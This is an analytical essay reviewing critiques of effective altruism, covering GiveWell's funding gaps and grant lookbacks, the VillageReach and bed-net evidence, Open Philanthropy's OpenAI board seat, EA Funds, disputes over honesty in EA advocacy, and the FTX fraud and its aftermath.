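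GiveWell doesn't publish a single total for its unfilled funding gap, and its statements this year are hard to reconcile. In February 2026, it expected to find far more excellent opportunities than it could fund in the coming years, and thought it might have to raise its funding cut-off. *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) explained in July that GiveWell had instead lowered the cut-off from 8 to 6. GiveWell sets the cut-off where it expects to be able to fund everything it finds above it, yet the same post describes needs that "far surpass" the money it expects to raise. Both statements can be true only if "needs" includes programmes that GiveWell hasn't yet found or checked, or that fall below the cut-off.

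This suggests that research staff and workable plans are now scarce as well as money. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) predicted that practical limits would probably stop GiveWell from spending all the money within the year. GiveWell has since reported that its research team grew from 38 to 79 people in two years. By September, in *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026), Coefficient Giving was asking whether the field had enough concrete plans to use the incoming money. Hoffman's suspicion that money wasn't the main thing missing looks more plausible in 2026 than it did in 2019.

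### Aid cuts and a larger test

The best evidence that money is what is missing comes from the 2025 cuts to foreign aid. The United States had been spending $12 billion to $15 billion a year on global health, between a fifth and a quarter of all such aid, by GiveWell's count. When the government froze payments, clinics that already had staff and patients lost their funding. *How one organization is trying to close the funding gap* (Childs, 2026), a report for the radio network NPR, which GiveWell supports financially, describes how GiveWell responded to one such case. A medical group in northern Cameroon had cut the number of health centres it staffed in one area from 14 to four. A local hospital director told GiveWell that it would be a catastrophe if the group left, and GiveWell gave $1.9 million to replace the lost American money for a year.

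Money was clearly what was missing there, but GiveWell could replace very little of it. It made 25 grants, worth about $53 million, in direct response to the cuts in 2025. Private donors as a whole give far less than governments. The Gates Foundation's record budget of $9 billion a year is 5 per cent of the remaining development aid, according to Founders Pledge's *Aid isn't dead*.

The cuts also appear to have killed many people. Kenny and Sandefur (2025), in *Update on Lives Lost from USAID Cuts*, estimated that the fall in American spending may have caused 500,000 to 1 million deaths. Researchers at the University of Washington estimated that deaths of children from preventable diseases rose by 200,000 in 2025. Edgecliffe-Johnson (2026), in *Gates Foundation CEO says philanthropists are ‘losing the argument’*, reported that the head of the foundation blamed this rise mainly on the cuts.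 These are model estimates too, and they don't show that donors could have saved all of these people for $5,000 each, but they make it hard to believe that global health has all the money it can use. Still, money isn't always enough. GiveWell warned that paying for malaria drugs achieves little if the cuts have also removed the people who hand them out.

Good Ventures has meanwhile begun to spend on the scale that Hoffman said someone who believed the numbers would. In July, Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, an increase that *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) called a "one-off surge". Four months later, Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures promised another $3.5 billion (Reid 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*),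 including $2 billion for malaria over two years.

That comes to $1 billion a year, not far short of the $1.55 billion that Hoffman calculated for halving malaria deaths. If GiveWell could spend all of it at $5,000 per life, it would save 200,000 people a year, about a third of the deaths in his figures. A fall that large ought to show up even in poor statistics. But the money will probably go to many countries while other donors cut their malaria budgets, so its effect will be much harder to isolate than in the experiment he asked for.

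## Did effective altruism check its results before asking for more trust?

By 2025 Coefficient Giving had committed more than $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations, relying largely on GiveWell's predictions of how many lives a grant would save. For most of its history, GiveWell did little to check afterwards whether those predictions were right. Hoffman made this complaint in April 2017 in *Effective Altruism is self-recommending*. He argued that effective altruists were treating people's trust in them as a record of results, and using it to ask for more trust.

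### The confidence game

Hoffman began with the example of a three-year-old girl whose parents gave her stickers on a chart for eating vegetables and going to sleep on time. One morning a parent found her covering the whole chart with stickers, apparently expecting praise. Once she could award the stickers herself, the chart no longer showed how she was behaving.

He then described Ponzi schemes. Madoff's investors believed their money was growing because Madoff told them so, and most of them left it with him, so he rarely had to prove that he could pay. Hoffman used "confidence game" for any venture in which someone gains other people's trust and uses it to get more investment. He did not think all of these were bad. He counted American Social Security as one, because it pays today's pensioners out of today's taxes, and many people are glad to have it. But he thought bad programmes benefit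 most when nobody checks them.

In effective altruism, he argued, people were borrowing against credit for doing good. GiveWell had earned some by evaluating charities carefully, and its founders then spent it on ventures that required more and more trust:

- GiveWell began by choosing among existing charities. A donor only had to believe that its staff chose better than other donors did.
- Open Philanthropy, then called GiveWell Labs, began helping to design new programmes. A donor now had to believe that its staff could judge an untried plan about as well as a charity's founder.
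- In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI and received a seat on its board. It had no specific programme in mind, so a donor had to believe that its leaders would make better decisions than the people running OpenAI.

Hoffman objected that nobody had checked the results of each of these steps before taking the next, though he didn't call any of them unreasonable in itself. When GiveWell measured its own impact, it counted visits to its website and the money people gave on its advice, both of which depend on how much people trust it. He still thought GiveWell was doing unusually well for a major funder.

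Some readers disliked the long opening about Ponzi schemes. One commenter on LessWrong thought it would make people expect an accusation of deliberate fraud, which Hoffman probably hadn't intended. Another hadn't quite known how the schemes worked and found the explanation helpful.

A bigger weakness in the comparison is that a Ponzi scheme collapses when its investors ask for their money back, but GiveWell's donors never expect repayment. If its estimates are wrong, the losers are poor people overseas who will never know that a donor meant to help them. A mistaken charity evaluator could therefore last much longer than a Ponzi scheme, without needing to grow. This gives donors more reason to want the checks Hoffman was asking for.

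A commenter on the EA Forum copy of *Effective altruism is self-recommending* replied that GiveWell had earned trust by publishing its reasoning, which let readers see that it made better decisions than they would. That is a good reason to prefer GiveWell's advice to one's own guess, but a careful argument can rest on a wrong number, and readers can't discover that from the argument alone. Hoffman answered that letting outsiders inspect the work is different from auditing the results. The commenter admitted never having thought to ask whether GiveWell had audited itself.

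### VillageReach

Hoffman's main example was VillageReach, a charity that improves the delivery of vaccines to clinics. It ran a pilot project in Cabo Delgado, a province of Mozambique, from 2002 to 2007. GiveWell made it a top-rated charity in 2009 and estimated that it could save a life for $1,000. Donors who followed GiveWell's recommendation gave more than $2 million, which VillageReach used to extend its delivery system to the rest of the country.

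GiveWell took VillageReach off its top list in late 2011 and explained on its page about the charity that the project had limited room for more funding. Hoffman emailed to ask about a long-run review. GiveWell replied that it hadn't made one a priority because it had found problems with the expansion and had come to doubt the pilot's results. Hoffman thought nobody reading the page would guess that the recommendation had probably been a mistake. GiveWell also still counted the $2 million on its impact page as money it had moved.

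On LessWrong, a commenter pointed to a March 2012 blog post in which GiveWell wrote that re-examining the pilot had "raised significant questions". A former VillageReach donor had found GiveWell's change of view fairly easy to notice. Hoffman accepted that the post was straightforward but wished it had been easier to find.

GiveWell's *Rethinking VillageReach's pilot project* (2012) pointed out that vaccination had also risen sharply in Niassa, a neighbouring province where VillageReach did not work. Both provinces might have spent pooled foreign aid on vaccination, but GiveWell couldn't establish whether they had. GiveWell concluded that two other charities had been "solidly better" choices even at the time it recommended VillageReach.

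A few days later GiveWell (2012) published a list of its own mistakes. It had no record of asking why vaccination rose in Niassa. It had copied a chart showing that clinics almost never ran out of vaccine, but hadn't asked for the underlying data, which turned out to have large gaps for nearly half of 2006, the year of the best results. It had also twice reported that vaccination fell after the pilot ended, once because it misread a survey and once when it only had figures on vaccine shortages. Ian Turner, a donor, commented that he had asked VillageReach about Niassa before giving in 2009. The charity had told him that Mozambique was still recovering from civil war and floods.

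All four mistakes made the pilot look more effective, since a fall in vaccination after VillageReach left would suggest that its work had mattered. A charity at the top of a ranking is probably there partly because of errors in its favour, so GiveWell should expect to find such mistakes about its first choice even if its staff are unbiased. This explains the two mistakes in the original review but not the two later ones, which are too few to show a bias.

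These posts largely clear GiveWell of hiding its doubts. They do less to answer Hoffman's complaint about results, because they mostly re-examine a pilot that ended before GiveWell's donors gave anything. Those donors paid for the expansion, and GiveWell never prioritized working out how many lives the expansion saved.

### GiveWell's reviews of its own grants

GiveWell began publishing formal reviews of past grants, which it calls lookbacks, in July 2025. In a comment on GiveWell's *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks*, Turner asked how lookbacks differed from the reviews GiveWell had been doing since 2011. A staff member answered that GiveWell had reviewed organisations and assessed major failures, but had "never conducted a formal evaluation of our past grants until now". This confirmed the main factual claim in Hoffman's essay, published eight years earlier.

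It discussed five of these grants in the first lookbacks and at a webinar in June 2026:

| Programme | What GiveWell expected | What it now estimates |
|---|---|---|
| New Incentives: payments for vaccinating babies, Nigeria | 4,300 deaths averted | 7,900 deaths averted |
| Helen Keller Intl: vitamin A supplements, Nigeria | 2,200 deaths averted | 450 deaths averted |
| Evidence Action: chlorine dispensers at water points | About half of people use them | About a sixth use them |
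| Against Malaria Foundation: bed nets, Democratic Republic of Congo | Child deaths fall by about 25 per cent | About the same |
| Results for Development: help for Tanzania's government with medicine supplies | More clinics stock amoxicillin | Stocked in about 90 per cent of clinics, up from 50, but the cause is uncertain |

New Incentives did better than expected because enrolling a child cost about $20 rather than $40. Helen Keller's vitamin A program did worse because newer data showed less vitamin A deficiency in Nigeria and more children already getting supplements. For the $5.5 million of its spending that was reviewed, the estimated cost of saving a life rose from $2,500 to about $12,000. By these estimates, the two grants together saved about 8,350 people, compared with a forecast of 6,500. GiveWell's errors went in both directions, but a donor who relied on its vitamin A forecast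 would have underestimated the cost of saving a life by a factor of about five.

GiveWell also made a mistake in the first lookback. It corrected its estimate of the deaths averted by all its funding to New Incentives from about 27,000 to 45,000, and admitted that it had misled readers by including money the charity hadn't spent yet.

Most of these figures are improved predictions, not counts of people saved. The reviewers replace the expected costs and enrolments with the real ones, then apply the results of older trials. In GiveWell's webinar *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), Alex Cohen, who leads the review team, said that the New Incentives lookback didn't establish whether the programme had reduced deaths. GiveWell's *Podcast Episode 29* adds that GiveWell reviews only some completed grants and chooses which ones. Reviews also take researchers away from looking for new grants, which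 was a bigger problem when GiveWell had half its present research staff.

The chlorine dispensers are the best argument for outside checks. GiveWell had relied on Evidence Action's own monitoring until a separate study in Kenya, which GiveWell had also funded, happened to cover some of the same areas and found far less use. GiveWell then paid an outside group to repeat the charity's survey. It now thinks the charity's field staff had not followed the rules for choosing households and reading the chlorine tests. GiveWell decided not to renew the grant, and Evidence Action is closing the programme in Malawi and shrinking it in Kenya and Uganda. Hoffman had accepted in 2017 that GiveWell at least verified that charities did the work, but in this case the verification was wrong too. *Reputation Hardening*, a post on the EA Forum, lists several other independent checks that GiveWell has since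 paid for.

The Tanzanian grant raised the same problem as VillageReach, because the government already wanted to stock more amoxicillin and might have done so without help. This time the reviewers compared amoxicillin with paracetamol and other medicines outside the project, and found that supplies of those had also grown, but more slowly. An official also told them that the charity had improved the government's forecasts of how much amoxicillin it would need. This evidence is modest, but GiveWell did ask whether the gains would have happened anyway, which it had failed to ask about Niassa.

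### The dispute over malaria data

Hoffman had also complained about the Against Malaria Foundation. The charity sent GiveWell figures on malaria cases in 2016 but considered them unreliable, so GiveWell didn't analyse them closely or plan to keep collecting them. Hoffman concluded that GiveWell had stopped checking whether the nets had any effect on malaria.

Gwern Branwen, a writer who has compiled research on correlation and causation, called this an "unfair gotcha" on the EA Forum. He argued that malaria can rise or fall for many reasons, which is why researchers ran randomised trials of bed nets. Nobody would have concluded that nets don't work if cases had gone up after a distribution, he said, so there was no point in collecting the figures. Hoffman found it hard to believe that an effect big enough to appear in trials would vanish when charities handed out nets across a country. He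 had seen no sign that GiveWell had calculated whether it would.

GiveWell reviewed the effect of nets in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where charities deliver them to different provinces in different years. Using a large household survey, the reviewers compared deaths among children born just before a campaign reached their province with deaths among children born just after, and found roughly the reduction that GiveWell had predicted. The review gives some support to both Branwen, who argued that raw case counts would prove little, and Hoffman, who argued that a useful test was possible. Cohen said that the data had been available earlier and that GiveWell had lacked the staff time, although AI tools had also made the work easier.

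GiveWell also sent interviewers to areas where the campaigns had problems. The interviewers heard about people making rafts out of nets, some fraud, and distributors giving extra nets to people they knew. GiveWell says it had allowed for about this much waste.

This is the best evidence so far that a GiveWell prediction came true, though GiveWell did the analysis itself and outsiders should repeat it. Meanwhile, GiveWell was preparing to spend far more on the same programme. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) describes a $276 million grant, approved in May, for 92 million nets in the same country. GiveWell expects the grant to save 67,000 people, and *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* calls it GiveWell's largest ever.

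### Outside reviews

In 2012 William MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded the Centre for Effective Altruism, suggested that GiveWell hire two top development economists for an independent review of its work. He argued that a charity evaluator may never find out that its ideas are bad, whereas a business with bad ideas loses money. GiveWell had commissioned some outside reviews but stopped in 2013. GiveWell's *external evaluation of our research* (2013) explained that it was hard to tell who was qualified, since no other organisation did very similar work, and that donors were already scrutinising the parts they cared about. GiveWell hoped to resume the reviews eventually. In December 2021 GiveWell (2021) still described external assessments as something it had done in the past.

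Outsiders now examine GiveWell's work more. GiveWell paid prizes in 2022 for the best criticisms of its estimates, and Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge a tenth of their income to effective charities, has evaluated GiveWell twice. *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* reported that GiveWell's cost-effectiveness analyses stood up to Giving What We Can's checks. *Our 2025 evaluations of evaluators* found progress in how GiveWell reviews its forecasts, but called for clearer explanations of its grants and of the subjective numbers in its models.

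Giving What We Can belongs to the same movement and relies on GiveWell's recommendations, so it is less independent than MacAskill's economists would have been. But in its early years it did its own research on charities and disagreed with GiveWell by declining to recommend VillageReach.

Some of the circularity Hoffman described remains. GiveWell still opens its yearly metrics report with the money it has raised and directed. When Coefficient Giving renewed its support in 2025, it said its past funding had saved over 100,000 lives, "based on GiveWell's estimates". Coefficient Giving's staff can question GiveWell's researchers directly, so they aren't trusting the estimates blindly, but small donors can't do the same.

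### The OpenAI board seat

The OpenAI grant was Open Philanthropy's largest, apart from its support for GiveWell's top charities. OpenAI was a nonprofit at the time, and its backers had pledged $1 billion. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. Karnofsky would join the board and, with one other director, oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance.

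Hoffman shared Open Philanthropy's worries about AI and thought the grant might improve matters slightly. But he saw no results showing that Karnofsky would guide OpenAI better than its founders, and asked why Open Philanthropy hadn't bought a board seat for a specialist such as Yudkowsky. When a reader asked Karnofsky about this, he said Open Philanthropy had considered outside candidates, but he declined to explain the choice. Karnofsky also shared a house with Dario Amodei, a leading researcher at OpenAI, and was engaged to Amodei's sister. Hoffman said these ties would not have worried him if the case for the grant had been clearer.

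One commenter on LessWrong replied that someone can want a board seat without thinking he is wiser than the managers, as long as he has something useful to add. That fairly describes a single seat, which let Karnofsky speak and vote but not give orders. Still, Open Philanthropy spent $30 million to get OpenAI to hear his advice, so it must have thought highly of it.

Karnofsky sat on the board until 2021. During his time there, OpenAI created a for-profit arm and took a $1 billion investment from Microsoft. Boards deliberate in private, so outsiders can't easily tell whether he made these decisions safer or what else he influenced. He left the year Amodei launched Anthropic with his sister Daniela, by then Karnofsky's wife, and other former OpenAI staff. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board later that year.

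In November 2023, Toner and three other directors dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Altman was back within five days, and Toner lost her seat. In October 2025, OpenAI turned its profit-making arm into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit kept about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint the company's directors.

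The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman but couldn't keep him out when the staff and the main investor opposed them. If Open Philanthropy was paying for a share of control, it got less control than it seemed to. It also hoped to learn about AI research and to influence OpenAI's thinking on safety, and Altman's return doesn't show whether it did either. Some critics also blame the grant for speeding up AI.

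### EA Funds

The Centre for Effective Altruism launched EA Funds in early 2017 so that donors could leave the choice of charities to an expert. It began with four funds, all run by staff of GiveWell or Open Philanthropy. Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy ran two of them, one for the long-run future and one for building the EA movement. The movement fund could give money to the Centre, where Beckstead was a trustee.

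Hoffman thought effective altruists had changed their pitch to donors. They had started by recommending particular charities for reasons donors could check. Now they were asking people on ordinary incomes to let the staff of a multi-billion-dollar foundation choose for them, although the foundation was already struggling to give away the money it had. One reader saw little difference, since following GiveWell's recommendations also meant deferring to experts. Hoffman answered that donors can dispute the claims in an argument for a charity, but have to judge the person when someone says "trust me".

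Hoffman wanted Giving What We Can to go back to focusing on global poverty, because many of its leaders had privately come to favour other causes. Gordon-Brown replied that its pledge hadn't mentioned global poverty since December 2014, so leaders who gave a tenth of their income to other effective charities were doing what they asked of others. Hoffman still thought that in practice the organisation tended to promise one thing and deliver another.

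He also accused the movement of overselling the funds. A member of the Centre's staff had described them as an early version meant to test the idea, but Giving What We Can was soon recommending them "as the highest impact option for donors". It later changed the wording to "for most donors".

Hoffman had to withdraw another piece of evidence. He had written that 80,000 Hours, an EA organisation that gives career advice, sent him an email calling the funds something like "a more effective way to give", though he warned that he had lost the email and might be misremembering it. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours told him its newsletter had never mentioned the funds, so Hoffman apologised and removed the claim. When someone found a different EA newsletter that he might have had in mind, he agreed its wording was much better than he remembered.

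The Centre had said it would reassess the funds after three months. A year after Hoffman's essay, a LessWrong commenter looked for evidence of what the funds had achieved and found only lists of grants and amounts. When the commenter wrote to the Centre for more, its staff pointed to the same lists. Committees took over Beckstead's funds later in 2018 and began to publish their reasons for many grants. Donors can now judge the committees' reasoning, but the committees write it when they make a grant, so it is still a prediction of what the grant will achieve.

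## Do effective altruists mislead people for the sake of the cause?

Effective altruists may have skipped these checks because they were busy or hopeful. Constantin suggested a worse reason in *EA Has a Lying Problem*, published in January 2017, a few months before Hoffman's essay on trust. She thought some effective altruists were willing to mislead the public because the money they raised would do good. This worried her because the movement attracted idealistic students at universities such as Stanford and Oxford, and she didn't want them taught that lying was the best way to do good.

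### Why a utilitarian might lie

Act-utilitarianism is the view that the right act is whichever one has the best total consequences. Many effective altruists find utilitarian ideas attractive, although nobody has to accept them to join. Constantin asked her readers to imagine a perfect act-utilitarian who knows exactly how to do the most good. He would have a reason to gather as much money and power as he could, since he would use them well, and to lie whenever lying helped him gather them. Taken far enough, his behaviour would look just like that of someone who wanted power for its own sake.

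Real people don't know the consequences so exactly. Suppose a fundraiser can raise an extra $10,000 by making a false claim, but exposure would cost her charity $2 million in later donations. If the chance of exposure is 1 per cent, the expected cost is $20,000, so she shouldn't lie. If she persuades herself that the chance is only 0.1 per cent, the expected cost falls to $2,000 and lying looks like her duty. Her decision depends on an estimate she would like to be low.

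In a follow-up post, Constantin wrote that she was not a utilitarian and thought people should trust the general rule "be honest" over their guess that a particular lie is a good idea. She added that utilitarians have reasons to follow the rule too, because other people cooperate more readily with someone they can rely on. In the comments under *Between honesty and perjury*, his essay on the dispute, Hoffman argued that if other people are also trying to do good, deceiving them makes them less able to do it.

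Constantin's best argument was that lying for the cause would seem just as justified if effective altruism did no good and only claimed to. Donors who know the facts might notice that a programme doesn't work, and a charity that deceives them loses that check on its mistakes.

### What individuals wrote

These arguments against lying don't establish that effective altruists lie. Constantin based that claim partly on comments by three people on the EA Forum and Facebook, which she acknowledged were informal remarks and not official statements.

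Two of the three worked at 80,000 Hours, and both were answering a post by Alyssa Vance that questioned the Giving What We Can pledge. Ben Todd, the chief executive of 80,000 Hours, wrote that replying to such criticism took a long time, could make an organisation look bad and did little for growth or fundraising. He suggested that critics show their posts to the organisation first. Constantin took this to mean that EA organisations would rather recruit uncritical donors than find out whether they were going in the right direction.

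Todd answered that he often found criticism extremely valuable and regretted it if he had discouraged any. He pointed out 80,000 Hours publishes a list of its mistakes. Constantin then withdrew her interpretation and admitted she had put words in his mouth. Hoffman thought Todd had described good practice, but called it a tax on criticism if supporters didn't have to follow it too. Readers would then hear too much praise even if nobody wrote anything false.

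Constantin had a better case against Robert Wiblin, the director of research at 80,000 Hours, over his comments on the Giving What We Can pledge. People who sign the pledge promise to give "for the rest of my life or until the day I retire". Vance thought this was too much to promise for someone who couldn't predict her future, especially a student. Wiblin replied that a looser interpretation would attract more people, and that everyone should use whichever interpretation "produces the best outcome". He compared the pledge to marriage vows, which people sometimes break when a marriage becomes harmful. He also suspected that autistic people take promises more literally than others do.

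Constantin discussed this under the heading "Keeping promises is a symptom of autism", which was unfair to Wiblin. Michael Dickens, who is on the autism spectrum and had argued against Wiblin, said he hadn't felt dismissed and thought people were reading bad intentions into the remark. But Wiblin's view of the pledge is hard to defend. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, pointed out that you don't need to promise something if you will do it only when you want to. The comparison with marriage doesn't help much, because people are supposed to hesitate before they marry. If some people sign believing they can never leave while others feel free to stop, the first group will give up more than they would have if they had known.

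Wiblin was still arguing openly about what a word meant. Giving What We Can's FAQ said that members could leave, although the pledge page didn't. One donor who hesitated to sign recalled that staff had been "not at all pushy". MacAskill, who then ran the Centre for Effective Altruism, said that a promise gives someone a very strong but not overriding reason to act. He admitted that people were more confused about the pledge than he had realised and said he would write a clarification.

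### Leaflets and paid promoters

Constantin also criticised Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE), which recommends animal charities much as GiveWell recommends health charities. Some of ACE's recommendations relied on an estimate of how many people give up meat after reading a leaflet. One study behind the estimate had followed 486 students, one of whom became a vegetarian. In another, which ACE ran itself, people who got a leaflet ate no less meat and other animal products than people who didn't. Constantin said that ACE had made up its figures and called this lying.

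If leaflets cost 10 cents each, the first study's result of one new vegetarian for every 486 leaflets would mean a cost of about $49 per vegetarian, which many animal advocates would consider a bargain. But the study had no comparison group, so nobody could tell whether the student would have stopped eating meat anyway. ACE's own study had a comparison group and found no benefit, so donors had little reason to believe the estimate.

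Jacy Reese, an animal advocate who had worked on ACE's estimates, agreed that this one had serious problems. He called the evidence weak and said the staff didn't have time to fix everything. He also counted his own intuition as evidence. Constantin objected that his intuition might help him make decisions but gave other people no reason to donate. She later conceded that he might just have worded this badly.

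Hoffman found a clearer problem on ACE's website. On its leafleting page, ACE described the evidence as "among the strongest bodies of evidence" on ways of helping animals. This could be literally true if the evidence for everything else was even weaker, and elsewhere ACE admitted that the evidence was very weak. But a donor who read only that page might well conclude that leaflets worked.

Hoffman compared this to a New York Times article reporting that only a third of economists on a panel thought school vouchers would help students. The figure was about right, but only 19 per cent had disagreed, and most of the rest were undecided. He argued that it's enough for a lawyer to say only true things, because the other side's lawyer will supply whatever is missing. A donor reading a charity's website sees only one side, so she needs the charity to try to inform her.

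This explains what was wrong at ACE better than the word "lying" does. Critics had complained publicly about the page since at least 2015, and ACE's staff had repeatedly replied that they understood and were revising it. They added a disclaimer only after Constantin's post, though a hostile article that made the same complaint in late 2016 may also have prompted it. Nobody showed that the staff meant to deceive donors, but they left the misleading page up for more than a year after critics had warned them.

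The other organisation she criticised was Intentional Insights, which a history professor named Gleb Tsipursky ran to promote effective altruism and rational thinking. She accused it of paying people to praise it, exaggerating its popularity and claiming ties to EA organisations that it didn't have. Her claim that it had paid for likes was probably wrong. Hoffman later concluded that Tsipursky had paid Facebook to promote his posts and may have attracted fake likes by accident. But Tsipursky did have paid staff praise the posts, and he wasn't open about this when people asked him directly.

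Constantin credited the Centre for Effective Altruism for having repudiated Intentional Insights, and MacAskill for having publicly condemned the reasoning that the ends justify the means. Hoffman had also been pleased, but he began to wonder whether Tsipursky had copied the movement's leaders and offended people mainly by being dishonest "in poor taste". He said he was unsure, and he had no evidence that the leaders were doing anything comparable.

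### How effective altruists answered

In her follow-up, Constantin praised effective altruists for answering her arguments and changing their minds in response to evidence. She also conceded, "None of the things I quoted were lies." She now thought "dishonesty" would have been a better word for the title, and apologised for exaggerating. During the argument she had claimed that she exaggerated on purpose, which one critic on the EA Forum considered hypocritical in an essay about honesty. She said the claim had been an emotional outburst and that she didn't believe it.

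She still defended choosing the worst quotations that she and her friends had noticed. She argued that if several members of a government make racist remarks, people can reasonably suspect that the government has a problem with racism. The quotations can justify a similar suspicion, but a few bad ones from a large and talkative movement don't show how common the attitude is, and she had not counted how often effective altruists argued for honesty.

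Some replies gave Constantin better evidence than the original quotations that people held the view she was attacking. Holly Elmore, whom Constantin described as a respected member of the community, asked what would follow if persuading "easy marks" to donate really did save more lives. "How many lives is extra respect worth?" she wrote. Elmore was only asking people to weigh honesty against lives, and one of Constantin's critics thought Elmore would allow dishonesty only for large gains. Tsipursky went further and said that people who refused to lie cared more about being honest than about doing the most good.

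The same critic replied that effective altruists had challenged all of her examples at the time, and that EA organisations usually admit their mistakes and change. He thought they were more honest than almost any other group he knew. This is a good answer to the charge that the movement tolerates lying, and the treatment of Intentional Insights supports it. ACE is a poor example of an organisation admitting mistakes and changing, though, because effective altruists challenged its leafleting page long before the page changed.

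Raymond Arnold, who writes about how communities reason, thought that Constantin was roughly right on the facts but hadn't argued in the cooperative spirit she was recommending. He agreed that effective altruists needed higher standards than other movements, though he was less firm than she was that they should never bend the truth. In a comment on Hoffman's essay, he doubted that people could yet meet Hoffman's standard in ordinary conversation, because writing precisely enough never to mislead anyone is exhausting. He didn't want to punish people who fell short of it as if they had lied. That allowance is sensible for a Facebook comment, but less so for a charity's fundraising page, which the charity has time to check.

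### Vegan advocacy in 2023

In 2023, a blogger who had been active in EA discussions since 2014 accused the movement's vegan advocates of lying about nutrition and discouraging others from discussing it. Vegans need a source of vitamin B12, usually a supplement, and she had met effective altruists who gave up animal products without knowing this. When she wrote about it, some advocates argued with her about the effect on animals as well as the facts.

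Her main example was Martín Soto, who she said wanted to suppress public discussion of vegan nutrition. Soto replied that she had misrepresented him. He accepted that some vegans ate badly and was happy for her to test and help them. He objected to how she presented her results, because he expected many readers to conclude that they need not care as much about animals. Her summary left out this worry about the community's ethics, which he considered the most important part of his argument.

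She did overstate his position. But Soto also thought that using uncertain findings to spread such a message would do harm, even though he wasn't accusing her of saying anything false. Most people consider the effects of what they say, and tactful wording isn't deception. It becomes a problem when readers don't get information they need. For example, a new vegan who has never heard of B12 may become ill.

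Another person she quoted, Mendonca (2023), denied presenting a large study of Seventh-day Adventists' diets as close to a randomised trial. Mendonca had called it a good observational study and noted that its findings were weak. A LessWrong reader who later checked parts of the post against the original comments concluded that it misdescribed people's views too often to deserve a place in the site's annual review.

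Other examples are stronger. A data scientist at a plant-based meat company argued that cats could live on vegan food and cited a review of the research. The blogger found that only four of the studies in it had used blood tests, on 39 animals in total, and that more than half of those animals had eaten vegetarian rather than vegan food. He had used the evidence carelessly, but when she asked, he conceded that the review didn't make a strong or clear case, then cited another paper. She also reported a counterexample. When someone asked on the EA Forum whether to avoid giving vegan restaurants bad reviews in case this led people to eat more meat, nearly everyone said no.

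She mostly used comments on her own posts and didn't try to choose a representative sample, so her examples have the same weakness as Constantin's. They make it likely that some advocates judge true statements partly by their consequences, but they don't show that vegan advocates in general lie.

### FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried is the most serious case. After a conversation with MacAskill as a student, he decided to earn money and give it away. He founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and became one of the movement's largest donors. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a year later a jury convicted him on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy. He is serving 25 years in prison.

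Sam Bankman-Fried told customers that their money was safe while he moved billions of dollars of it to Alameda Research, a hedge fund he controlled. He spent some of it on property, investments and political donations, and falsified records to hide what he had done. Associated Press' *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* (2026) gives trial judge Lewis Kaplan's figures for the losses: about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders. Kaplan also found that Bankman-Fried had repeatedly committed perjury at his trial.

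Bankman-Fried appealed, arguing that Kaplan had stopped him from showing that FTX had enough assets to repay everyone. Three judges rejected the appeal in June 2026. They held that he had defrauded customers as soon as he moved their money, "regardless of how strongly he believed he might later return the money", as The Spokesman-Review's *Sam Bankman-Fried loses bid to overturn crypto fraud conviction* reported. According to The Block's *Sam Bankman-Fried asks Supreme Court to overturn fraud conviction* (2026), he has since asked the Supreme Court to take the case, arguing that customers have got their money back with interest.

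The courts didn't have to decide whether Bankman-Fried stole for the greater good, and the evidence is mixed. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and pleaded guilty, testified that he called himself a utilitarian and didn't believe utilitarianism could justify rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal". If she was right, he had reasoned much as Constantin feared. But after the collapse he agreed with a journalist that much of his talk about ethics had been a front. According to The Spokesman-Review, Kaplan said at the sentencing that Bankman-Fried knew he was doing wrong and had misjudged his chances of "getting caught". The fundraiser in the earlier example would also want to believe those chances were low.

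Investigators found no sign that the movement's leaders knew about the fraud at FTX. Effective Ventures, the parent organisation of the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, hired the law firm Mintz to examine its relationship with FTX. Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures wrote in *EV updates* (2023) that Mintz had conducted dozens of interviews, reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents, and found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known. Halperin (2023), who worked on the investigation, confirmed this and added that three of Bankman-Fried's colleagues had testified that only they and he knew.

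Effective Ventures paid for the investigation and has not published the details, so the testimony is the stronger evidence. Britain's Charity Commission examined how the trustees had handled FTX's money. According to Effective Ventures (2024), the commission found no evidence that conflicts of interest over the funds went unmanaged or that any trustee acted against the charity's interests. Protos' *Probe finds Effective Ventures charity acted ‘diligently’ after FTX collapse* reported that the trustees had set the money aside and warned the National Crime Agency that it might be criminal. The British and American arms of Effective Ventures agreed to pay FTX $26.8 million.

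EA leaders could have ignored good reasons to distrust Bankman-Fried without knowing about his fraud. Some of his early colleagues quit Alameda in 2018, partly over its risk management and business ethics. Rebecca Kagan, who resigned from the board of Effective Ventures, later wrote that some EA leaders had ignored warning signs about him and promoted him as a good person. An EA Forum post, *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership...*, repeats her call for an outside inquiry and argues that some leaders' statements about reforms after FTX could mislead people. The post also calls it "incredibly unlikely" that any of them knew about the fraud or should have expected it. In *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures*, Effective Ventures admitted that it made mistakes that hurt the community.

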